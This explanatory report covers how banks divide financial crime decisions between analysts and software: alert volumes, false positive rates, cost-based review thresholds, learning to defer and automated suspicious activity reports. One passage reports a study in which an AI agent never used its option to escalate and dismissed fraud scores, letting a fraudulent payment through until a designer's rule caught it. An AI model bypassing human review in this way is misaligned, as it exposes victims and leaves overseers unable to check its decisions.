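# Human-in-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop decisions in financial crime control

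## The decisions, and where a person can stand in them

Financial crime control means keeping criminal money out of the financial system and telling the authorities when it seems to have got in. Banks do most of this work, and benefit agencies and police forces do related work. Software first compares payments and customers with patterns that may indicate crime, and raises an alert when it finds a match. What happens next varies between institutions, and often within one. An investigator may read the alert and decide what to do, or the software may dismiss the alert or stop the payment without anyone looking at the case.

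### Laundering, fraud and sanctions

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look lawful, as when a drug dealer deposits cash as the takings of a car wash. The bank did not see the earlier crime, so it has little to go on beyond the pattern of payments. Nobody complains when laundering succeeds, so the bank seldom learns what it missed. Fraud, by contrast, has a victim who usually notices the loss and reports it. The money can be gone in seconds, so a fraud check has to work before the payment leaves. Sanctions are government bans on dealing with listed people, companies or states. The bank compares names with a list, and the hard part is telling a listed person from someone who shares the name. Once the match is certain, the bank has almost no discretion.

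Private firms bear most of the duty to look for money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard in 40 Recommendations. According to Swift, the bank messaging network, core elements of that standard include monitoring clients' transactions and reporting suspicious activity, and member states have written the standard into national law. Those laws bind banks and usually also money transmitters, casinos and some professions, such as accountants. Public regulators then check the firms. In the United States, financial regulators oversee compliance with the anti-laundering requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the present regime complicated, expensive and seemingly far from effective, though they grant that its effectiveness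 is hard to measure.

### One case, from deposit to closed account

An American caterer whose customers pay cash for weekend weddings might deposit about $9,700 on three Mondays in a row. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some criminals split their deposits to stay under that limit, a practice known as structuring. The caterer's deposits match a typical rule against structuring that Microsoft describes, which picks out customers' cash transactions between $9,500 and $9,999 over some period.

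In the standard process that PwC (2019) describes, a surveillance platform takes in transaction data and generates an alert, which a person then investigates. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) lists what that person may receive with the alert: the rule that fired and its threshold, the transactions in the relevant period, the customer's profile, the bank's own policies and notes from earlier cases. So far the alert has taken some of an analyst's time but has not affected the caterer. It is the easiest step to undo, but it can stay on record, since Torres and colleagues count a customer's prior alerts among the evidence for the next one.

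The analyst now dismisses the alert, keeps the customer under watch or escalates the matter to a full investigation. If the caterer is honest, the alert was a false positive, meaning a lawful transaction or innocent person flagged as suspicious. If she is laundering money and the analyst dismisses the alert, the result is a missed case, a term that also covers crime that never set off an alert. A missed case harms the victims of whatever crime the cash came from, who are strangers to the bank. A bank can reopen a closed alert, but in the process PwC describes, nobody does any further work on it. When banks do reopen alerts, the pressure tends to come from outside. In Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018), the consultant Joshua Fruth describes how a regulator that fines a bank often also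 orders a "lookback", which can return tens of thousands of old alerts to analysts for review.

If the analyst escalates instead, an investigator goes through the caterer's account history and any linked accounts, and may ask her for invoices. If the suspicion survives, the bank must send a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) to the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives and analyses such reports. Some countries call it a suspicious transaction report. The bank does not need proof to file one. It must also keep the matter from the caterer, because telling a customer about a report or an investigation, known as tipping off, is usually an offence. A report is hard to undo, because the bank can send a correction but cannot take back what officials have already read, and the caterer cannot contest the report without knowing about it.

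A bank can act against the money itself without waiting for a report, and in fraud and sanctions work it often does this first. The mildest measure is a payment block, which stops one transfer and so affects both the payer and the payee. Moneyhub, a financial data company, describes a familiar kind of mistaken block, in which an unusual but legitimate purchase is flagged and delayed, the customer calls support, and an analyst clears it. The bank can release the payment within minutes once someone looks at it, but by then the customer may have lost the purchase, such as a flat that went to another buyer. Letting a fraudulent payment through can be even harder to reverse, because the fraudster moves the money on as soon as it arrives.

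An account freeze blocks all the money the caterer has in the bank, including what she needs for rent and her waiters' wages. The bank, or the authority that ordered the freeze, can lift it, but that doesn't undo the missed payments. If the freeze resulted from a SAR, the staff who answer her calls may be unable to tell her why her card has stopped working. Account closure ends her relationship with the bank. The bank could take her back later, but by then she will have had to look for another bank, and others may have refused her.

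### In, on and out of the loop

A design is human-in-the-loop if no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. It is human-out-of-the-loop if the system decides and acts with no person involved in the individual case. Under a human-on-the-loop design the system acts alone while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. These terms describe the handling of a particular decision, and one bank can easily use all of them on the same day. An invented but ordinary arrangement might look like this:

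| Decision | What the software does | What a person does | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment that looks like theft | Declines it at once | Nothing in the individual case | Out of the loop |
| Laundering alert with a low risk score | Dismisses it | Nothing in the individual case | Out of the loop |
| Large transfer to a new payee | Holds it | Watches the held payments and releases mistaken ones | On the loop |
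| Laundering alert with a high risk score | Gathers evidence and drafts a SAR | Reads the file and decides whether to report | In the loop |
| Closing a customer's account | Recommends closure | Approves or refuses | In the loop |

In automatic closure, software dismisses an alert without a person reading it. Banks can limit this with guardrails, which are rules that send certain cases to a person instead. For instance, a bank might forbid automatic closure for any customer it has reported before. The bank's cutoff between low and high scores depends partly on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

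The labels show a person's place in the decision process but not what the person does there. Someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a shift without reading them still counts as in the loop, which is why the test in data protection law is whether the involvement was meaningful.

They also tend to hide the largest automated decision, the one not to raise an alert. If the caterer had deposited $9,400 each Monday, the structuring rule would not have flagged her and no analyst would have reviewed her case. Fruth's remark that laundering detection "is already automated, just not predictive" is fair. A bank that prides itself on human review applies it only to the small share of payments its software flags, and the software has handled the rest without a human in the loop for decades.

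### Volume and cost

Automation appeals to banks mainly because there are so many alerts. Osterrieder (2025), in lecture notes on compliance technology, describes monitoring as a funnel that reduces millions of payments to thousands of alerts and then hundreds of SARs. Microsoft estimates that a small or medium-sized bank runs more than 20 rules with at least three variations of each, or more than 60 tests, any of which can flag an innocent customer. The number of alerts can also jump for reasons unrelated to crime. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, reports a common complaint from colleagues whose system produced a few hundred alerts a month before an upgrade and thousands after it.

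Industry-wide totals are much less certain. SAS's *What is Transaction Monitoring in AML?*, a software vendor's guide, suggests that firms could be investigating between 8.8 and 124 million false cases, a fourteenfold range. These figures seem to be inferred from the number of reports filed, because dividing about 620,000 by the guide's assumed detection rates of 7 and 0.5 per cent produces both.

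PwC's *Productivity process excellence in financial crime compliance* estimates the major yearly costs of transaction monitoring at a mid-tier organisation with 100 analysts as $6.8 million, $1.2 million and $1 million. That is about $90,000 per analyst, and analysts spend most of their working day on alerts that lead nowhere. SAS points out that worthless cases can also create a backlog that delays the real ones, and Moneyhub says that each false alert makes the next one seem less important to the person reading it. A simpler reason to automate card fraud decisions is that no analyst could approve every purchase while the customer stands at the till.

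### How firm is "90 to 95 per cent"?

Almost everyone who writes about the subject states that 90 to 95 per cent of alerts are false, but the source of the figure is hard to trace. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) puts the rate for rule-based systems above 95 per cent but gives no primary data. IBTimes UK's *The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Drive* gives "up to 95%" and credits industry surveys. Furst gives 90 to 95 per cent and attributes it to a PwC report. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) gives more than 90 per cent for most banks, in a footnote with no source. Fruth wrote in 2018 that analysts close over 95 per cent of alerts at the first review and that about 98 per cent never lead to a SAR, also without data. Osterrieder gives a range of 95 to 99 per cent.

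The figure can therefore be traced only to consultancies, which do not give a count of alerts at identified banks, the number that analysts cleared, or the test they applied. Many of the people who repeat the figure also sell ways to reduce it, but that is no reason to think it badly wrong. The estimates are all above 90 per cent, and analysts who do the work seem to recognise this from experience. The figure is best read as a rough magnitude. It cannot support arguments that depend on the difference between 90 and 98 per cent, which is the difference between one useful alert in ten and one in fifty.

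The word "false" is also misleading, because in practice it means that an analyst closed the alert. An analyst who wrongly clears a launderer therefore adds to the count of false positives. Likewise, a "true" alert is often just one that ended in a report. According to McKinsey's footnote, 80 to 90 per cent of the SARs that come out of alerts lead to no action. Combined with Fruth's figure, this means that 1,000 alerts yield 20 reports, of which two to four lead to any action. These figures show that a "true positive" is very different from a caught criminal, although the estimates are too rough to combine with much confidence, and an FIU may find a use for a report years later.

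The phrase "false positive rate" also has two meanings, and the literature slides between them. One is the share of alerts that are false. The other, standard in statistics, is the share of lawful transactions that the system flags. Write *p* for the share of transactions that are criminal, *d* for the share of those that the system catches, and *f* for the share of lawful transactions it flags by mistake. Then

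share of alerts that are false = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*].

Suppose that one transaction in 1,000 is criminal, and that a system flags 90 per cent of criminal transactions and 3 per cent of lawful ones. Out of a million transactions it flags 900 criminal and 29,970 lawful, so 97 per cent of its alerts are false. If it flagged only 0.3 per cent of lawful transactions, 77 per cent of its alerts would still be false. Nie and colleagues cite a machine-learning system with false positives below 3 per cent, "compared to >95% in rule-based systems". If the smaller number is a share of lawful transactions and the larger a share of alerts, the two cannot be meaningfully compared. Most alerts are false mainly because the crime is rare. Better software can reduce the proportion, but for the foreseeable future someone or something will have to sort through alerts that mostly concern innocent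 people.

### How much AI decides alone

The newest official evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results, which were published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 per cent use AI. Of the 105 that answered detailed questions about AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of steps on their own), 80 per cent have deployed some.

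The same proportion, 80 per cent, use agents to support human decisions. Some 46 per cent of the firms use agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22 per cent use agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2 per cent, about two firms, have agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9 per cent expect to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

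The 2 per cent is not the share of firms with people out of the loop. An agent that acts within predefined rules, such as software that closes low-scoring alerts, may well handle individual cases with no person involved. The survey also covers the whole of finance, from coding assistants to insurance, and an old-fashioned rule that declines a card payment may not count as AI.

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from different ways of counting. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), surveyed 118 firms and counted uses of AI, while the new figures on agents count firms. It found some automated decision-making in 55 per cent of uses. Of those, 24 per cent were "semi-autonomous", meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Decision-making was fully autonomous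 in 2 per cent of uses, which matches this year's 2 per cent of firms only by coincidence. A third of the firms were using AI to detect fraud. CIO Dive reports far higher figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, which found agents at 62 per cent of financial firms and some kind of autonomy at 93 per cent of those. The British regulators would probably have classed many of the same firms under predefined rules or conditional autonomy.

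The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, relays the view that "traditional manual oversight" does not suit the technology, and that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. A person on the loop needs to be able to see what the system is doing. In the British figures, 94 per cent of the firms that answered in full have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half report monitoring their systems continuously.

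## Deciding which cases go to a person

A bank that splits cases between analysts and software needs a rule for deciding which go where. The rule usually starts from a risk score, a number that a model gives to each payment, customer or alert. The bank sets two cut-offs for the score. The software closes cases below the lower cut-off and acts on those above the upper one, for instance by blocking the payment or freezing the account. An analyst decides the cases in between. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes this as ordinary practice in fraud work.

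A bank can also leave out the top route. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes illustrative score cut-offs at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95. About one transaction in 20,000 would score above 0.95, and even that would lead only to a faster decision on whether to report.

### Deriving the two thresholds

The cut-offs come from comparing what each route costs on average. Let *p* be the probability that a case is criminal, *M* the cost of a missed case, *F* the cost of acting against an innocent person and *r* the cost of a review. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let *m* be the share of criminal cases they clear and *f* the share of innocent ones they act against. If correct decisions cost nothing beyond the review itself, the expected costs are:

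- automatic closure: *pM*
- automatic action: (1 − *p*)*F*
- review: *r* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

Review costs less than closure when *r* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF* < *pM*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the lower threshold:

*p* > (*r* + *fF*) / ((1 − *m*)*M* + *fF*).

The same comparison with automatic action gives the upper one:

*p* < ((1 − *f*)*F* − *r*) / ((1 − *f*)*F* + *mM*).

In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) trace the idea of assigning a cost to abstention back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, in which handing over a case has a single fixed cost. Adding *m* and *f* accounts for the reviewer's own mistakes, which matter a good deal.

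At a hypothetical bank, a review costs $50, a missed case costs $10,000, and reviewers miss 20 per cent of criminals and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of innocent people. If a mistaken payment block costs $2,000, the lower threshold is 150/8,100, or about 1.9 per cent, and the upper is 1,850/3,900, or about 47 per cent. If the action is instead an account freeze that cuts a customer off from their wages, and a mistaken freeze costs $20,000, the thresholds rise to 1,050/9,000 and 18,950/21,000, so people review the cases between about 11.7 and 90 per cent.

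| Probability of crime | Cost of acting wrongly | Close | Review | Act | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $500 | $245 | $1,900 | Review |
| 5% | $20,000 | $500 | $1,100 | $19,000 | Close |
| 60% | $2,000 | $6,000 | $1,290 | $800 | Act |
| 60% | $20,000 | $6,000 | $1,650 | $8,000 | Review |

### Why the band moves

The upper threshold rises because the more harm a mistaken freeze does, the surer the bank should be before it lets software impose one. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the lower threshold rises too. If they wrongly freeze one innocent customer in twenty, they cause an average of $1,000 of harm per innocent customer they review, which is twenty times the cost of the review. A customer with a 5 per cent chance of guilt is then better left alone. Sending every doubtful customer to a reviewer who can freeze accounts puts innocent customers at risk.

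Less careful reviewers make the band narrower. If they missed half of all criminals instead of a fifth, the band in the first example would shrink to between 2.9 and 27 per cent. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows, in a model of security alerts, that reviewers' mistakes also limit the benefit of sending them more cases. When analysts with an assumed accuracy of 90 per cent reviewed every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent. However, the detection rate also fell, from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent, because the analysts dismissed some real attacks. These figures depend on the assumed accuracy, and a later section covers how accurate real reviewers are.

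The band can also vanish. Review has most to offer at *p* = *F*/(*F* + *M*), where closing and acting cost the same. Even there it pays only if

*r* < (1 − *m* − *f*)*FM* / (*F* + *M*).

In the first example the limit is $1,250, far above the $50 cost of a review. For a card purchase where a missed fraud costs $100 and a mistaken refusal costs $20, the limit is $12.50, so no score would justify a $50 review. Card payments would therefore be decided without a person even if customers were willing to wait at the till.

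### Scores that are not probabilities

The thresholds are probabilities, so the rule works only if the scores are probabilities too. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that among the cases a model scores at *p*, a fraction *p* should turn out positive. If 1,000 payments score 0.02, about 20 should be fraudulent. A model can rank cases very well and still be poorly calibrated, because good ranking requires only that riskier cases get higher scores.

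A common cause is the way developers train models on rare events. If one case in 1,000 is criminal, a model can be right 99.9 per cent of the time by predicting that every case is lawful, so developers often discard lawful cases until the two kinds are equal in number. The model then scores cases as if half of them were criminal, which multiplies the odds behind every score by 999. A payment with a 1 per cent chance of being fraudulent has odds of 1 to 99. These become about 10 to 1, which gives a score of 91 per cent. In the first example, the software should close that case, but with the uncorrected score it blocks the payment.

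Liu measured the effect of discarding ordinary cases on five public datasets, none of them about fraud, using the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 ordinary cases for each rare one, the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set that remained, about 50 cases. But the control experiment used a balanced sample of the same size, which is almost the same procedure, so it cannot clearly separate the effect of the small training set from the effect of balancing it.

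Developers can easily correct raw scores by fitting a curve that converts them into the frequencies observed in held-back data. For models trained with SMOTE, a method that adds artificial rare cases instead of discarding common ones, this cut the average gap from 0.061 to 0.021 with almost no loss in ranking. But the usual accuracy measures do not reveal the problem, and few people look for it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found that none reported a calibration measure.

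Risk estimates that are accurate on average can still be too inaccurate near a low threshold. An error of two percentage points matters little near a threshold of 47 per cent, but near a threshold of 1.9 per cent it can double the number of criminals whose cases the software closes.

### Whose costs count

The bank has to choose a value for *F*, and its own cost is the easiest to measure. But after a mistaken freeze, the bank handles a few phone calls and perhaps loses an account, while the customer may lose their home. If the bank enters $2,000 when the full harm is $20,000, its software will freeze every account that scores between 47 and 90 per cent, although an analyst should have examined each one, and the bank's own calculations won't show the error. A value of *M* based on the bank's own losses also leaves out harm in laundering cases, where the victims are strangers and the bank mainly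 risks a fine.

Developers sometimes avoid judging how much worse it is to miss a fraud than to refuse an honest applicant, and work backwards from a target instead. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) simulated fraud screening on a public dataset of one million artificial account applications, generated from real ones. They allowed the model to refuse 5 per cent of honest applicants, which put its cut-off at 0.051. They then used Charles Elkan's result that, without a reviewer, the best cut-off *t* satisfies *F*/*M* = *t*/(1 − *t*), where *F* is the weight given to refusing an honest applicant and *M* the weight given to missing a fraud. Missing one fraud therefore counts as much as refusing about 19 honest people. They point out that a refused applicant may be left without a bank account or access to credit, but they derive the ratio from the 5 per cent target, not from an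 estimate of that harm.

A single total also doesn't show which applicants are harmed by the mistakes. In the same simulation, the model alone wrongly refused one age group about three times as often as the other, and models trained on this data tend to disadvantage applicants aged 50 and over. Alves and colleagues made some of their simulated analysts even harsher on older applicants. Teams of these analysts had slightly lower total costs than ordinary teams, but the gap between the age groups widened to more than four to one. A bank that chose reviewers by total cost alone would therefore have chosen the analysts who treated older applicants unfairly.

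Kalan and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require putting a price on the harm. The bank sets one limit on the share of criminal cases the software may clear and another on the share of innocent ones it may act against. An algorithm then looks for the rule that meets both limits while sending as few cases as possible to people. A board may well find it easier to agree on "no more than one innocent customer in 1,000" than on the dollar value of a missed rent payment. But someone still has to choose the limits, and they cover only the software's mistakes, so a case sent to a person doesn't count as an error even if that person decides it wrongly.

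### Reviewers in short supply

The formula assumes that the bank can buy any number of reviews for $50 each. A real team has a fixed number of hours, so an analyst who reads one file has less time for another. If counting that lost review raises *r* to $500, the band in the first example narrows to between 7.4 and 36 per cent. The cases most worth reviewing are those near 17 per cent, where closing and acting cost the same. This conflicts with the habit of working down from the highest score, though that makes sense wherever the bank cannot act automatically.

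*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when the queue of alerts grows too long in Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Pix carries about 5.9 billion transfers a month and completes each one irreversibly within seconds. Victims can ask for their money back, but in 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9 per cent of the value in accepted claims. A bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no analyst has made a decision by then, the payment goes through, even though the system is nominally human-in-the-loop.

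In the simulation, a team of six analysts took about six minutes over a typical case. When their hours were spread evenly across the day, 52 per cent of alerts expired before anyone read them. Scheduling the same hours to match the flow of payments cut this to 2 per cent, so changing the staff rota looks like a cheaper safeguard than improving the model.

Zeimarani and colleagues also compared two rules for setting the cut-offs. One kept them fixed and blocked the very highest scores without review. The other blocked nothing automatically and raised its alert cut-off as the queue lengthened. With six analysts, the fixed rule was clearly better: losses were 12 per cent of victims' money, against 22 per cent under the queue-aware rule. With three analysts, 77 per cent of the fixed rule's alerts expired and losses rose to 32 per cent, against 31 per cent under the queue-aware rule, a difference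 too small to show which was better. Thresholds tuned for a full team may therefore not work when fewer analysts are available, such as during holidays.

These results depend on assumptions about reviewer accuracy that had no public source. The simulation assumed that analysts would stop 85 per cent of the account takeovers they reviewed but only 55 per cent of scams in which the victim makes the payment willingly, and that they would wrongly refuse 3 per cent of lawful payments. Analysts still made most of the wrongful refusals because they handled so many cases. Of roughly 404 lawful transfers that the fixed rule refused over 20 days, analysts refused 361 and the software 43. When the simulated scores were poor, however, so many payments received the maximum score that the software blocked about 423,000 lawful ones, and doing nothing would have been far cheaper.

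Deng tested a three-route system on European card payments and found that people had to review 46 per cent of them on average, but all of them in at least one period in twenty. A team sized for the average would be unable to review all the payments in those periods.

### Criminals who learn the thresholds

Criminals can learn a threshold and stay below it, as they have long done by structuring deposits to avoid the reporting limit. A score threshold is harder to discover than a published limit, but a fraudster can send a few small payments and see which ones go through. Once the fraudster finds a pattern that scores low, payments that fit it keep scoring low even as the probability that they are criminal rises. The scores are then miscalibrated just below the lower threshold, where no person reviews the payments.

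A bank learns only after a delay whether an approved payment was fraudulent. Deng proves that past outcomes and current scores therefore guarantee nothing about the accuracy of today's automated decisions unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast things change. Without that assumption, any records the bank holds are consistent with today's automated decisions being all right or all wrong, because the outcomes that would show which have not arrived yet.

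Deng's remedy is to have people check a random sample of cases, including ones the software decided. The bank automates decisions only where the error rate estimated from these checks, with an allowance for their age, stays under a limit. On a dataset of online payments, with a limit of 2 per cent fraud among automatic approvals, the software could handle 84 per cent of payments if nothing changed over time. That share fell to 5 per cent if the bank allowed for the risk to grow each day by 2.5 per cent of the limit, and to zero if it allowed for twice that growth. How much a bank can safely automate may therefore depend more on how fast criminals adapt than on how good its model is.

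The evidence for automatic blocking was weaker than for automatic approval. Only one of the three historical datasets, made up of Bitcoin transactions, ever provided enough evidence to block cases automatically while keeping lawful ones to at most 5 per cent of those blocked. The checks also take up the analysts' time that automation is supposed to save. In the online payments data, people had to review 27 per cent of the total when 5 per cent of cases were checked, 23 per cent when 10 per cent were checked, and 38 per cent when 30 per cent were checked. The trade-off would remain in a working bank, but the exact figures would differ because Deng simulated both the checks and the delays.

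### Learning to defer

The rule so far assumes that every reviewer has the same error rates. In practice, an analyst who is quick to spot a stolen card may be poor at recognising a scam. A method called learning to defer trains a model to choose, case by case, between deciding by itself and handing the case to a particular reviewer. An older method, rejection learning, uses only the model's confidence, so it hands over cases where the model has low confidence even if the reviewers are more likely to get them wrong.

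In the simplest version, the system estimates how likely the model and each reviewer are to be right about a case. The model decides the case if it is more likely to be right than every reviewer. Otherwise the case goes to the reviewer most likely to be right. Where the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the system compares expected costs instead, which amounts to using the earlier formula with a separate *m* and *f* for each reviewer and each type of case. It learns these values from past decisions whose outcomes the bank knows. This method might send every case to the best analyst, so a practical version has to assign cases in batches, keeping within each person's daily limit.

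Public records of named analysts' fraud decisions are not available, so researchers have had to simulate the analysts. Alves and colleagues created 50 for *FiFAR* and tested 300 scenarios with different team sizes, absences and workloads. The model alone made weighted errors totalling 918, with a missed fraud counting as one. A simple form of rejection learning refused the cases with the top 5 per cent of scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. With a mixed team, this reduced the total to around 750. Two methods that tried to predict each analyst's mistakes did slightly worse, at 765 to 790, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds to learn from. Predicting mistakes helped with some teams whose analysts followed simpler patterns.

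Analysts who relied heavily on the model's score were individually about as accurate as the others. Under the simple method, however, a team of them reduced the cost only to about 815, while a team of standard analysts reduced it to about 740. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the software adds little, however accurate they are, and testing each analyst's accuracy separately would not reveal this problem.

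A follow-up experiment gave better results for modelling analysts individually. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used teams of nine simulated analysts and chose the best allocation for a whole batch of cases at once. The paper reports that this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. The method was clearly the best in five of six scenarios and had no clear advantage over random allocation in the sixth. In one typical scenario, errors cost 4.58 per 100 alerts with the model alone, 4.0 with random allocation and 3.4 with the paper's method, so about half of the gain came from involving people at all.

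That gain came partly from the experiment's assumption that analysts would do better, on average, than refusing every flagged application. In every test, each analyst and the model received about a tenth of the alerts, so the results are evidence about how to divide work among people, but not about how much work people should have. If the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's record will look worse. The 2024 paper suggests giving everyone some random cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

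Later work relaxes some of these assumptions, mostly without testing on fraud data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) chooses among several reviewers without training a separate routing model. Zhang and Rosewarne (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, account for reviewers who tire as their workload grows, and report better results than methods that assume people perform equally well all day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers reviewers who have backlogs and answer late. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds the option of paying for more information before anyone decides, such as a report on the customer's device in its illustrative bank example. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that missing records and changes in reviewers' behaviour remain problems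 for the theory, and warns that accountability can be unclear when a model and a person share a decision.

Without specific training, an AI agent may fail to call a person when it should. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) gave an agent 60 fraud investigations and the option to escalate any of them, and the agent never used it. It disagreed with the fraud-scoring model in eight cases, each time concluding that a payment was lawful when the model had scored it as probably fraudulent. One of those payments, scored at 0.677, was fraudulent. It reached a person only because the designers had added a rule that escalated any case in which the agent dismissed a score above 0.65.

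## Closing alerts and reporting suspicion without an investigator

In a money laundering case, software can close an alert that no person has read, or send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR) that no person has considered. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, agreed, with conditions, to a bank's request to report suspected structuring based on an alert alone. The bank stood to save a good deal of work, because structuring accounted for about 18 per cent of SAR activity in a 2018 industry survey, according to the law firm Covington's summary of the letter, *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019).

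### A report from an alert alone

The bank's system searches US consumer accounts for a short list of predefined structuring patterns. When it finds one, and nothing takes the case out of the automatic route, software fills in the SAR form and writes the narrative explaining what happened. The narrative gives the customer's name, accounts, job and time with the bank, and lists the cash transactions with their dates and branches. The bank then files the report, generally within 30 days of the alert. Branch employees can also raise alerts, in which case the software copies the employee's words into the report.

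The guardrails apply both before and after filing:

| Stage | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | The customer has also set off another kind of alert | A person investigates |
| Before filing | The bank has reported the customer before | A person investigates |
| Before filing | High-risk activity close to the deposits, such as wires to or from certain countries | A person investigates |
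| After filing | Any new alert within 90 days | A person reviews the old and new transactions |
| After filing | Law enforcement asks for the data behind the report | A person investigates and, if necessary, amends the report or files another |
| After filing | A sample check finds that a report lacks information | The bank amends the report and improves the process |

Software can report each customer only once, because an earlier SAR excludes the customer from automated reporting, but customers remain eligible if an analyst closed their earlier alert. The process covers only consumers, so suppose the caterer with the $9,700 deposits keeps her takings in a personal account. If the same pattern sets off the same alert this year, the software reports her, even though an analyst looked at her invoices last year and cleared her.

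All the guardrails send the customers who look more dangerous to human reviewers, and none of them picks out customers who are probably innocent. The bank is therefore treating *F*, the cost of a mistaken action in the formula for routing cases, as close to zero when the action is a report.

### Why structuring was the easy case

A national bank must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that someone designed them to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements. The OCC reads these words as including some duty to look at the transactions and judge whether they really are suspicious, but the amount of inquiry depends on the type of transaction. Several cash deposits close together, each just under the reporting limit, can be an objective reason to suspect structuring without any further facts. Software can establish that reason by checking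 amounts and dates.

A separate part of the rule covers transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer. The bank must report these only if it "knows of no reasonable explanation for the transaction after examining the available facts". If a retired teacher receives $60,000 from abroad, the payment is unusual, but it may be an inheritance, and the bank has to look for such an explanation before it can say it knows of none. In its 2019 letter, the OCC assumed that a person would examine the facts. AI agents can now do some of this work, but the letter gives little guidance on whether that would count as the bank's examination.

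One weakness in the argument about structuring is that the legal definition depends on the customer's purpose. Depositing $9,700 is lawful unless the customer does it to avoid a report. The OCC describes the judgment as lacking complexity, which is true of the arithmetic, but a bank cannot determine the caterer's reasons from the amounts alone. According to a footnote, a bank may still rebut the suspicion through a manual investigation. The bank proposed to remove that investigation, which is the valuable part of the process for an honest customer.

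A bank could file every required report and still breach a second regulation, which requires procedures "reasonably designed" to ensure compliance. The OCC warned that a bank could breach it by failing to oversee the system and keep it up to date. If the software missed a material amount of structuring, or let alerts pile up, the bank might breach both rules.

The OCC relied on the bank's own description of the process and did not promise that every automatic report would be complete. It refused the bank's request for a "regulatory sandbox", in which supervisors would have refrained from citing violations or imposing penalties. It gave no view on the parallel rules of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that serves as the American FIU. The bank had applied to FinCEN separately. However, the bank could later extend automation beyond structuring to other reports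 as long as its controls kept pace, and the OCC would monitor the changes through ordinary supervision.

The most important question the OCC left open is whether the federal "safe harbor", which protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file, covers reports filed by this process. The OCC declined to answer because that was for FinCEN to interpret. Appeal courts have disagreed about whether the protection depends on the bank's state of mind. In *Lopez v First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit required a good-faith suspicion that someone had broken the law, but in *Lee v Bankers Trust* (1999), the Second Circuit found no good-faith requirement in the statute. Under the Eleventh Circuit's reading, a customer who somehow learned of an automatic report could ask who at the bank had held the suspicion.

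### Can software suspect?

American banks can largely avoid this question. The duty to report falls on the bank, and whether it "has reason to suspect" depends on what the facts would support, regardless of what anyone thought about them. If a customer's deposits give reason to suspect structuring, the duty arises even if no employee has noticed them.

English law defines suspicion by what a person thinks. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a prosecution for helping someone keep criminal proceeds, the Court of Appeal held that to suspect something is to think there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough. The law normally treats a company's thoughts as those of the people who act for it, so a court would probably still look for a person who had the suspicion, even if a fraud model had given the payment a 40 per cent chance of being criminal.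 Such a score does, in a sense, identify a more than fanciful possibility, probably more precisely than most bank officers could.

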